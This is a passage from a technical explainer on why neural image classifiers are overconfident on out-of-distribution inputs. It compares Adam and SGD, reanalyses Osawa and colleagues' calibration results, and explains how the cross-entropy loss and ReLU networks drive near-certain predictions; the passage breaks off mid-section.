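# Adam, SGD and overconfidence on out-of-distribution inputs in neural classifiers

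## Confidence on unfamiliar inputs, and how SGD and Adam train a network

Adam and stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are algorithms, or optimisers, for training neural networks. Both adjust a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps that lower its error on a set of training examples. They differ in how they choose the size of each step. A neural classifier is a network that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes and assigns a probability to each class. These probabilities are often wrong, sometimes badly, on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. For example, a network trained on pictures of animals and vehicles may give a photograph of a house number a 99.9% probability of being a truck.

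Overconfidence matters wherever a low probability is supposed to prompt further review. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnosis network that should pass a case to a doctor when its confidence is low, which a network that is nearly certain about everything would never do.

In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) found that networks they had trained with Adam often put nearly all the probability on one class for images unlike the training set. This is evidence that Adam-trained networks are overconfident. There is less evidence that they are more overconfident than SGD-trained networks, and it is mixed. Judging either claim requires care because the usual scores measure different things, and a network can do well on one and terribly on another.

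### From logits to probabilities

A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ numbers for each input $x$, one per class, called logits and written $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one. The class with the largest logit is the prediction, and its probability, $\hat p = \max_k p_k$, is the network's confidence. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves them unchanged. The exponential grows fast, so even modest differences can make the probabilities very unequal. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave this as a reason why OOD inputs seldom produce nearly equal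 probabilities.

The softmax also forces the network to assign any input to the known classes, because the probabilities sum to one over the $K$ classes in the training set and no part of the output stands for "none of these". A network trained only on cats and dogs will divide 100% between cat and dog when given an aeroplane. It could divide it equally, but nothing in the training pushes it to do so. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the network has learned whatever features tell cats from dogs, so if the aeroplane happens to have some of the dog features, the output will be a confident "dog". The paper separates label uncertainty, or doubt about which known class applies, from OOD uncertainty, or doubt about whether the input belongs with the training data. Softmax probabilities express only label uncertainty.

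A network's uncertainty about an input does not reliably show whether the input is OOD. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, contains many pictures to which several labels apply. Li and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet are unusually uncertain about these pictures, even though they are an ordinary part of the training data. The same networks were about as uncertain about pictures of striped textures, which are OOD for them, as they were about familiar photographs.

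One possible fix is to add a class for everything else. Li and colleagues trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans, which are similar to cups, to the extra class, but it failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. The fix therefore works if developers can predict what unfamiliar inputs will look like, which they often can't do.

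### Entropy, with a ten-class example

Confidence looks only at the top class. Predictive entropy uses the whole distribution:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and the maximum for ten classes is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats.

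Suppose that a ten-class network gives one class a logit that exceeds the nine others by a gap $g$, and that those nine are equal. The formulas then reduce to

$$\hat p = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+9}, \qquad H = \ln(e^{g}+9) - g\,\hat p .$$

| Gap $g$ | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.451 | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0045 |
| 15 | 0.999997 | 0.00004 |

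Doubling every logit, for example by doubling the weights of the network's last layer, widens a gap of 5 to a gap of 10 and divides the entropy by about 77. The predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Near-zero entropies therefore reflect the scale of the logits as much as anything the network has learned to recognise. When the top class is also the correct one, the gap is called the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit.

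### Calibration and negative log-likelihood

High confidence is no fault where the network is right. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is correct: out of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. With $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat P$ for the confidence, Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

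$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check this exactly with a finite number of predictions, so the usual measure groups them. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the accuracy and the mean confidence within each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

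$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A bin with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.70 has a gap of 0.25. The gap is an absolute value, so a bin with the two numbers swapped has the same gap. ECE alone therefore can't distinguish an overconfident network from an underconfident one, which requires comparing confidence with accuracy in the individual bins.

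Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores the probability that the network gave to the correct class $y_i$ of each input $x_i$:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_{y_i}(x_i)$$

The NLL is also the loss that training normally minimises, under the name cross-entropy. In the ten-class example, widening the gap from 5 to 10 lowers the loss on a correct prediction from 0.059 to 0.0004 and raises the loss on a wrong one from 5.06 to 10.0. Once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can therefore lower its training loss further just by widening the gaps, as Guo and colleagues point out for large networks. On new images, where some predictions are wrong, the same widening can raise the NLL. They observed this in a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, the test error fell from 29% to 27%, but the network's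 probabilities got worse, as measured by the test NLL.

### Telling familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones

If a classifier trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles is given an image of a house number, every class it can predict is wrong. Any high confidence on an input like this, which belongs to none of the known classes, is therefore overconfidence. Perfect calibration would require a confidence of zero, but the ten softmax probabilities sum to one, so the largest must be at least 0.1.

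For OOD inputs researchers usually measure something else. They turn the network's output into a score $s(x)$, such as the confidence or minus the entropy, and see how well the score separates in-distribution inputs (new inputs from the same source as the training data) from OOD ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input:

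$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}\bigl(s(x_{\text{in}}) > s(x_{\text{out}})\bigr)$$

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%. The other common measure, the false positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR), fixes a threshold $\tau$ that 95% of in-distribution inputs exceed and reports the share of OOD inputs that also exceed it:

$$\mathrm{FPR}_{95} = \mathbb{P}\bigl(s(x_{\text{out}}) > \tau\bigr), \quad \text{where } \mathbb{P}\bigl(s(x_{\text{in}}) > \tau\bigr) = 0.95$$

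FPR95 is the share of OOD images that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, so lower is better. It can show many errors even when AUROC is high. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and tested it on crops from another photo collection. Plain softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 95.3%, but 34.7% of the OOD images still passed the threshold. In more recent tests by Li and colleagues on 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the average FPR95 for scores computed from the logits was over 60%.

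Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. Take the ten-class network again and suppose that every in-distribution image has a gap between 16 and 18 and every OOD image a gap between 10 and 14. All the confidences are above 0.9995 and all the entropies below 0.005 nats, so a histogram would show a single spike at zero for both sets. The AUROC is nonetheless 100%, and the FPR at 95% TPR is zero. (There is a practical limit to this: at a gap of about 20, single-precision arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1, and the order dissolves into ties.)

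Real networks show a milder version of this. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network with Adam on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and fed it random noise. Its average confidence was 91% on one kind of noise, with an AUROC of 90%, and 83% on another, with an AUROC of 99%. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collects three published AUROCs for plain softmax confidence in CIFAR-10 networks tested on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. All three are between 89.9% and 91.8%. These results are consistent with the networks being overconfident.

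Detection can also improve while the confidences become meaningless as probabilities. Liang and colleagues divided all logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax, and with the crops they set it to 1,000. In the ten-class example, this shrinks a gap of 10 to 0.01 and lowers the confidence to about 0.101, close to the minimum of 0.1. Together with a small adjustment to each image's pixels, it cut the share of OOD images accepted as in-distribution from 34.7% to 4.3%.

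Calibration and OOD detection are separate goals, and recent studies have repeatedly found that improving one need not improve the other. In experiments in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), a training penalty for miscalibration improved calibration on familiar data but did not improve OOD detection. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for medical images: good calibration can justify choosing a model for familiar data, but its use on unfamiliar data needs a separate test. Models can also have similar AUROCs when one is much worse calibrated on familiar data. Osawa and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image network, on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images). On the validation images, the ECE was 0.262 with Adam and 0.024 with a method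 that learns a distribution over weights, while the AUROCs were 0.793 and 0.796.

Whether Adam makes a classifier overconfident is a question about the level of its probabilities, so the evidence has to come from confidences, entropies, ECE or NLL. An AUROC, whether good or bad, does not answer the question.

### The update rules

Training determines the logits, so the optimiser could in principle affect their scale. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) study how calibration develops during training, whereas the more common practice is to correct the probabilities afterwards.

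At each step $t$ an optimiser draws a small random batch of training examples and computes the gradient $g_t$, which gives, for every weight, the slope of the batch's loss with respect to that weight. Plain SGD moves each weight against its gradient by an amount proportional to it. SGD with momentum adds a running total of past steps:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + \alpha\, g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - m_t$$

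Here $\theta$ is the vector of weights, $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\beta$ is the momentum factor, commonly 0.9. If the gradient stays the same for many steps, the steps grow to $1/(1-\beta)$ times the plain SGD step, which is 10 times for $\beta = 0.9$. A weight whose gradient is a thousand times larger than another's still moves a thousand times as far.

Adam removes most of that difference. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keep two moving averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

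$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

Both averages start at zero and so come out too small in the early steps. Adam corrects for this and then divides one by the square root of the other:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

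Adam applies all operations to each weight separately. Kingma and Ba suggest a default learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.001. At each step, the average of the gradient keeps 90% of its old value ($\beta_1 = 0.9$) and the average of the squared gradient keeps 99.9% ($\beta_2 = 0.999$). The constant $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$.

On the first step, $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\hat v_1 = g_1^2$ after correction, so the ratio is almost exactly $+1$ or $-1$, and a weight with a gradient of 1 and a weight with a gradient of 0.001 both move by 0.001. Later on, a weight whose gradient keeps its sign still moves by nearly $\alpha$ at each step. If the sign keeps flipping, the positive and negative gradients cancel in $m$ while their squares add up in $v$, so the steps become small. Multiplying all gradients by a constant doesn't change the steps, because the constant cancels. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division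 by zero and matters only when gradients are tiny. For example, a steady gradient of $10^{-8}$ produces a step of half the normal size. Adam is over a decade old and remains one of the most widely used optimisers of its type, according to *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025).

One more ingredient bears directly on the size of the weights. L2 regularisation adds a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda'}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which adds $\lambda'\theta$ to the gradient and so pulls every weight towards zero. Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below one, $1-\lambda$, at each step. For plain SGD the two are the same thing, with $\lambda = \alpha\lambda'$. For Adam they are not. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that the L2 term passes through both moving averages together with the rest of the gradient, so the division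 by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ rescales it too. Take two weights of equal size with typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, and a penalty small beside both. Adam with L2 regularisation pulls the weight with the larger gradients towards zero about a hundred times more weakly. Their variant, AdamW, keeps the decay out of the averages:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\left(\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\,\theta_{t-1}\right)$$

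where $\eta_t$ is a schedule that changes the overall step size during training. Now both weights shrink by the same fraction per step. In their image-classification experiments this lowered Adam's test error by about 15% in relative terms. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) restates the distinction and limits the equivalence to unmodified SGD, which excludes SGD with momentum.

A difference in confidence between an Adam-trained and an SGD-trained network may come partly from unequal regularisation. Software libraries long offered L2 regularisation under the name "weight decay", so the same setting could shrink the weights by different amounts under each optimiser. This shrinkage affects confidence, and Guo and colleagues found that the calibration of their 110-layer network kept improving as they increased weight decay well past the amount that gave the best accuracy.

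SGD, Adam and AdamW each produce a single set of trained weights, called a point estimate. Bayesian averaging instead draws many sets of weights from the posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, the probability distribution over weights $\theta$ given the training data $\mathcal{D}$ and a prior, and averages their class probabilities. This lowers confidence on inputs where the sets of weights disagree about the class.

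## An experiment that found near-zero entropy in Adam-trained networks

The claim that Adam-trained networks are overconfident on OOD images comes from an experiment by Osawa and colleagues. They mainly wanted to show that variational inference, which fits a simple distribution over the weights, could train large image networks about as well as Adam, the standard method. Their method, VOGN (Variational Online Gauss-Newton), fits a Gaussian using an update that resembles Adam's. The OOD test was one of several checks on the quality of VOGN's probabilities.

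### Three networks and three sets of unfamiliar images

Osawa and colleagues trained three networks on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10: LeNet-5, which is small by modern standards; AlexNet, which is larger; and ResNet-18, which has 18 layers and was the most accurate. They trained LeNet-5 without data augmentation, ResNet-18 with it, and AlexNet both ways.

Each trained network then classified four sets of images. The 10,000 validation images of CIFAR-10 were the in-distribution set. The OOD sets were 73,257 house numbers from SVHN and two versions of 10,000 photographs from LSUN, which covers ten kinds of scene. In one version the photographs were randomly cropped, and in the other they were shrunk to size. No class in SVHN or LSUN resembles a class in CIFAR-10.

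The test compared Adam with VOGN and MC-dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. MC-dropout, short for Monte Carlo dropout, keeps switching units off after training, runs each image through several randomly thinned copies of the network and averages the results. VOGN averages too, over sets of weights drawn from its Gaussian. In both cases the probability of class $k$ is

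$$p_k(x) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_k\bigl(x;\theta^{(c)}\bigr),$$

where $\theta^{(c)}$ is one random draw and $C = 10$. Adam gives a point estimate, which amounts to $C = 1$.

Osawa and colleagues tuned each method's settings for good validation accuracy before measuring uncertainty. In the OOD test, they plotted histograms of predictive entropy and used the confidences to compute AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR, both averaged over three runs.

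### What the entropy histograms showed

A good classifier should have low entropy on many CIFAR-10 images and high entropy on out-of-distribution images of house numbers and scenes. Both conditions are necessary because a network that is unsure about everything would also have high entropy on the out-of-distribution images, without having learned to distinguish them from CIFAR-10 images.

On AlexNet and ResNet-18, VOGN came close to this, with entropies that were spread out on CIFAR-10 and high on the OOD sets. MC-dropout had high entropies almost everywhere, particularly on CIFAR-10, which Osawa and colleagues attributed to too much noise. With Adam, many entropies were zero, and they concluded that Adam "tends to classify out-of-distribution data too confidently".

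The paper gives no figure for "many". Its histograms still give a good indication of how high the probabilities were, since an entropy below 0.1 nats requires a confidence of about 98% or more.

LeNet-5 was an exception. Adam and MC-dropout both performed well on it, so Adam does not produce the pile-up of entropy values at zero in every network.

AUROC and FPR at 95% TPR, by contrast, "do not provide a clear story across architectures". Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so the evidence for overconfidence comes from the histograms.

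### SGD was missing from the OOD test

The experiment's main limitation is that Osawa and colleagues did not test SGD-trained networks on the OOD images. Their histograms support the claim that Adam-trained networks can be badly overconfident on unfamiliar data, but not that SGD would have done better.

MC-dropout is the closest method to SGD in the test. On AlexNet and ResNet-18, its listed settings are a learning rate of 0.1, a momentum factor of 0.9 and an L2 penalty of 0.0001, with no entry for a moving average of squared gradients. These look like settings for SGD with momentum, and in the ImageNet experiment the MC-dropout row matches the SGD row in every column. If MC-dropout was SGD with momentum plus dropout, it differed from Adam in its update rule, its use of dropout during training and its averaging at test time. Any of these differences could explain its higher entropies. Isolating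 the optimiser's effect would require training the same network with SGD and no dropout, or with Adam and dropout.

The comparison between Adam and VOGN has the same problem. On AlexNet and ResNet-18, the learning rate was 0.001 for Adam and 0.0001 for VOGN. VOGN also used a prior instead of ordinary weight decay, sampled the weights at random during training, and averaged its predictions over ten samples of the weights.

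### How closely each network fitted its training images

Adam's networks differed greatly in how well they fitted CIFAR-10, and the pile-up at zero appeared only on the architectures that fitted it closely. The results on familiar images were:

| Network | Method | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Training NLL | Validation NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, no augmentation | Adam | 72.0% | 67.7% | 0.733 | 0.937 | 0.021 |
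| | MC-dropout | 68.4% | 67.7% | 0.870 | 0.990 | 0.087 |
| | VOGN | 70.8% | 67.3% | 0.880 | 0.938 | 0.046 |
| AlexNet, no augmentation | Adam | 100.0% | 67.9% | 0.001 | 2.830 | 0.262 |
| | MC-dropout | 97.6% | 72.2% | 0.058 | 1.077 | 0.140 |
| | VOGN | 79.1% | 69.0% | 0.696 | 0.931 | 0.024 |
| AlexNet, augmentation | Adam | 97.9% | 73.6% | 0.057 | 1.480 | 0.262 |
| | MC-dropout | 80.7% | 77.0% | 0.470 | 0.667 | 0.114 |
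| | VOGN | 81.2% | 75.5% | 0.511 | 0.703 | 0.016 |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | Adam | 97.7% | 86.0% | 0.059 | 0.550 | 0.082 |
| | MC-dropout | 88.2% | 82.9% | 0.317 | 0.510 | 0.166 |
| | VOGN | 91.6% | 84.3% | 0.263 | 0.477 | 0.040 |

AlexNet without augmentation is the extreme case. Under Adam it classified every training image correctly, with a training NLL of 0.001, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for the correct class. On validation images it was right 67.9% of the time, but its NLL was 2.83. Giving each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would produce an NLL of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so by this measure the trained network did worse than blind guessing. Most of the loss must come from the 32% of images it got wrong. If all of it does, the loss on each mistake averages about 8.8, so the correct class typically received a probability of around 0.015%.

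VOGN was slightly more accurate than Adam on the validation images of the same task, although it classified only 79.1% of the training images correctly. Its validation NLL was 0.931, about a third of Adam's.

Osawa and colleagues remark that Adam overfitted the training set in most settings, and they suggest that LeNet-5 was an exception because it is too small to fit the images well. Under Adam, LeNet-5 got 28% of its training images wrong, and wide logit gaps would have been costly on those mistakes. AlexNet without augmentation made no mistakes on the training set, so wide gaps carried no such cost. This would explain why LeNet-5 under Adam had an ECE of 0.021, the lowest of any method on that network. (The others included Bayes by Backprop, an older variational method, at 0.045.)

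The networks differed in weight decay and learning-rate schedule as well as size. The weight decay for Adam was 0.01 on LeNet-5, 0.0001 on AlexNet and 0.0005 on ResNet-18. LeNet-5's setting was therefore 20 to 100 times higher than those of the networks that turned out overconfident, and Guo and colleagues had already found that more weight decay can improve calibration. Osawa and colleagues also cut the learning rate at epochs 80 and 120 on the larger networks (an epoch is one pass through the training set) but kept it constant on LeNet-5. LeNet-5's small size and strong weight decay could each have held its confidence down.

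Close fit to the training set does not fully explain Adam's poor validation NLL either, since other networks fit about as closely and gave much better probabilities. MC-dropout on AlexNet without augmentation had a training NLL of 0.058, and Adam on AlexNet with augmentation had one of 0.057. The Adam network was slightly more accurate on validation images, at 73.6% against 72.2%, but its validation NLL was much worse, at 1.480 against 1.077. This comparison is rough, since random crops and flips may affect the training NLL. In an earlier version of the paper by Osawa and colleagues, VOGN reached 98.7% training accuracy on AlexNet without augmentation, nearly as high as Adam's, but its validation NLL was 1.12 against Adam's 2.83.

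The ResNet-18 results suggest that ECE is not a reliable guide to OOD behaviour. Adam's ECE on that network was 0.082, about half MC-dropout's 0.166, yet this is one of the networks on which Adam had many entropies at zero. MC-dropout usually erred in the opposite direction, towards underconfidence. If it was underconfident throughout, its average confidence was only about 66%, for an accuracy of 83%.

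Across the five combinations of network and data, including the one on ImageNet, VOGN was best or tied for best on 10 of 15 scores for NLL, ECE and AUROC. These AUROCs, unlike those in the OOD test, measure how well confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions on validation images. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper by Osawa and colleagues, called the results "not very impressive compared with other baselines" given the more complicated training.

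### Two calibration figures that look doubtful

Adam's ECE (0.262) and AUROC (0.793) on AlexNet are the same with and without augmentation, and so are their standard deviations. The accuracies and NLLs differ clearly between the two settings, so a coincidence is unlikely. The published conference version of Osawa and colleagues' paper has the same repetition.

The same ECE of 0.262 appears for both networks, probably because someone copied it from one row to the other, and the accuracies suggest that the augmented network's entry is the wrong one. According to Osawa and colleagues, Adam's confidence was consistently above its accuracy. If that holds in every bin, the ECE equals the average confidence minus the overall accuracy. The unaugmented network's accuracy of 67.9% then implies an average confidence of 94.1%, which is believable for a network that fitted its training set perfectly.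 The augmented network's accuracy of 73.6% implies an average confidence of 99.8%. It would then have been far more confident than the unaugmented network, even though it fitted the training images less closely and had about half the validation NLL. The unaugmented network's ECE is therefore the safer one to use.

VOGN's ECE of 0.024 on AlexNet without augmentation may be left over from an earlier network. The earlier version of the paper lists the same ECE and AUROC as the final version, although VOGN's training accuracy was 98.7% in the earlier version and 79.1% in the final one. Even without the ECE, the results still show a contrast with Adam, because VOGN's validation NLL was far lower than Adam's in both versions.

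### SGD and Adam on ImageNet

Osawa and colleagues included SGD only in a larger experiment, in which they trained ResNet-18 on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs and validated it on 50,000 others. They also added two more pairs of methods. OGN (online Gauss-Newton) scales its steps much as VOGN does, but without the randomness, and keeps a single set of weights. K-FAC scales each step by a richer estimate of the loss's curvature that accounts for how the weights within a layer interact, and Noisy K-FAC is its variational version.

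| Method | Result of training | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Training NLL | Validation NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | point estimate | 82.6% | 67.8% | 0.675 | 1.38 | 0.067 |
| Adam | point estimate | 81.0% | 66.4% | 0.723 | 1.44 | 0.064 |
| OGN | point estimate | 85.3% | 65.8% | 0.526 | 1.60 | 0.128 |
| VOGN | distribution over weights | 73.9% | 67.4% | 1.020 | 1.37 | 0.029 |
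| K-FAC | point estimate | 83.7% | 66.6% | 0.571 | 1.49 | 0.158 |
| Noisy K-FAC | distribution over weights | 72.3% | 66.4% | 1.075 | 1.44 | 0.080 |
| MC-dropout | average of thinned networks | 73.0% | 65.6% | 1.120 | 1.43 | 0.012 |

Adam's ECE was 0.003 lower than SGD's. Osawa and colleagues give no standard deviation for either figure, but those they give for other methods range from 0.001 to 0.005, so a difference of 0.003 is too small to rank the two. Adam's validation NLL and accuracy were slightly worse than SGD's. The two networks also fitted the training set about equally well, unlike the Adam and VOGN networks on CIFAR-10.

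This result covers only one pair of settings. The peak learning rate was 1.6 for SGD and 0.0016 for Adam, which is a normal difference given how differently they scale their steps. Both had a regularisation setting of 0.0001, but Osawa and colleagues list it as an L2 penalty for SGD and as weight decay for Adam, so the weights could have shrunk by different amounts and changed either ECE. They also didn't test the ImageNet networks on OOD images, so the near-tie applies only to familiar photographs. Direct comparisons of SGD and Adam on shifted or unfamiliar data have to come from other experiments.

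Making an update variational had a much larger effect. The ECE fell from 0.128 with OGN to 0.029 with VOGN, and from 0.158 with K-FAC to 0.080 with Noisy K-FAC. The 0.158 for K-FAC is less certain than the other figures, because the earlier version of the paper gives 0.097 with the same accuracies and NLL. With that value, the improvement from K-FAC to Noisy K-FAC would be 0.017 instead of 0.078.

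SGD and Adam gave similar calibration here, but OGN and K-FAC, which also produce point estimates, had ECEs about twice as high. The choice of optimiser, along with its settings, may therefore matter even when the result is a point estimate. OGN and K-FAC also fitted the training set more closely. In OGN's case, weaker regularisation may have contributed, since its L2 penalty was a tenth of SGD's.

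### Averaging or a looser fit

The variational methods also fitted the training set much less closely than their deterministic counterparts. Training NLL was 1.020 with VOGN, compared with 0.526 with OGN, and 1.075 with Noisy K-FAC, compared with 0.571 with K-FAC. The variational methods' better calibration could come from averaging over weights at prediction time, or from using random weights during training, which keeps the network from fitting every image so tightly. The settings also differed slightly between the variational and deterministic methods.

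Two further experiments by Osawa and colleagues suggest that both play a part. They took a single trained VOGN model and raised the number of weight draws per validation image from 10 to 100. The fit to the training set stayed the same, but validation accuracy and log-likelihood improved, so the extra averaging must be the cause. They did not report ECE for this test, so the effect on calibration is an inference.

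The other experiment varied the prior, which controls how far the weights may move from zero. With a prior variance of 0.00075, VOGN's training accuracy on ImageNet exceeded its validation accuracy by 2.29 percentage points. With a variance ten times larger, the gap was 6.38 points, and the gap in log-likelihood grew from 0.12 to 0.34. Osawa and colleagues note that a looser prior brings the solution closer to that of a non-Bayesian method, including its overfitting. The choice of prior thus affects how closely a variational method fits the training data, and may also affect its calibration. However, the larger variance also improved validation accuracy and likelihood.

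Noisy K-FAC learned a distribution over the weights and fitted the training set more loosely than VOGN, but its ECE of 0.080 was higher than the 0.064 of Adam's point estimate, so neither property guarantees better calibration. Osawa and colleagues did not compare Noisy K-FAC on CIFAR-10 because they found it difficult to tune.

MC-dropout had the lowest ECE on ImageNet, 0.012, compared with 0.067 for SGD. That gap is many times the difference between SGD and Adam. MC-dropout's listed settings match those of SGD, so this comparison is the closest the paper comes to holding the optimiser fixed while adding randomness and averaging. Validation accuracy was about two points lower than with SGD, and validation NLL was slightly worse. The result also required what Osawa and colleagues describe as excessive tuning of the dropout rate. A rate of 10% had worked best on CIFAR-10 but performed badly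 on ImageNet, where they settled on 5%. On LeNet-5, training accuracy was 10.3 points above validation accuracy at a dropout rate of 1%, 1.4 points above at 10%, and 7.7 points below at 20%.

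## Why a single trained network is confident far from its data under any optimiser

Adam's update rule can't fully explain the overconfidence that Osawa and colleagues found, because two of the causes are present under every optimiser. Widening the logit gaps on correctly classified examples always lowers the cross-entropy loss, however wide the gaps already are, and many common architectures extrapolate to near-certain predictions on extreme inputs. The first cause probably matters more for photographs.

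### The loss rewards ever wider gaps

With two classes and a margin $m$, the cross-entropy loss on an example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. This loss keeps falling as $m$ grows but never reaches zero, so a network that classifies every training image correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its logits. No finite set of weights minimises the loss, and the same holds for more than two classes.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how fast the weights grow in the simplest case, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on data that a flat boundary can separate. After $t$ steps the weights are

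$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t),$$

where $\hat w$ points in the direction that keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and the remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of the weights settles while their length grows forever. The growth is slow because the gradient shrinks like $e^{-m}$: raising the smallest margin by 1 takes about 2.7 times as many steps in total, and raising it by 5 takes about 150 times as many. The training loss falls in proportion to $1/t$. On a validation example that ends up on the wrong side of the boundary, however, the loss grows like $\ln t$.

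Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum and no regularisation:

| Epoch | Weight norm | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

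The network was trained without an adaptive optimiser, and it became more accurate while its probabilities became much worse. If all the validation loss came from the mistakes, the average loss per mistake rose from about 4 to about 13. A loss of 13 means the correct class received a probability of roughly two in a million.

The proof covers linear classifiers and a few restricted kinds of deep network. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports similar behaviour on grokking tasks, where a network memorises its training set long before it generalises. After training accuracy reached 100%, the updates mostly enlarged the logits without moving the boundaries between classes.

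In practice, the growth stops when training ends, when weight decay balances it or when the computer's arithmetic runs out of precision. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, trained a small transformer on modular addition with AdamW, using a version of the loss that avoids rounding errors. With weight decay, the margin over all the other classes combined levelled off at about 18. In similar runs without weight decay, it kept rising. Even a margin of 18 corresponds to a confidence within about 0.00000002 of 1, so limiting the logits does not by itself prevent very high confidence. The loss rewards the growth under any optimiser, though the optimiser affects its speed and direction.

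Scaling up the last layer widens the gap between the logits for an image of a house number just as it does for a training image of a truck, even though the training loss and its gradient don't depend on any images of house numbers.

### How a ReLU network behaves far from its data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a large class of networks becomes certain about almost any input when that input is multiplied by a large enough number. These networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$.

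A ReLU passes its input through unchanged when it is on and outputs zero when it is off. As long as no unit switches, every layer multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant, so the network's logits are $Vx + a$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$. A network with $N$ units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$. The regions are convex, so a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it.

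Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The input moves along a straight ray away from the origin. Because the regions are convex, the ray can't leave one and come back, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. In this outer region, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l),$$

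where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ eventually wins, and its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Its probability is

$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k} e^{-(z_k - z_l)}},$$

which tends to 1 because every term in the sum tends to zero.

The theorem has three conditions:

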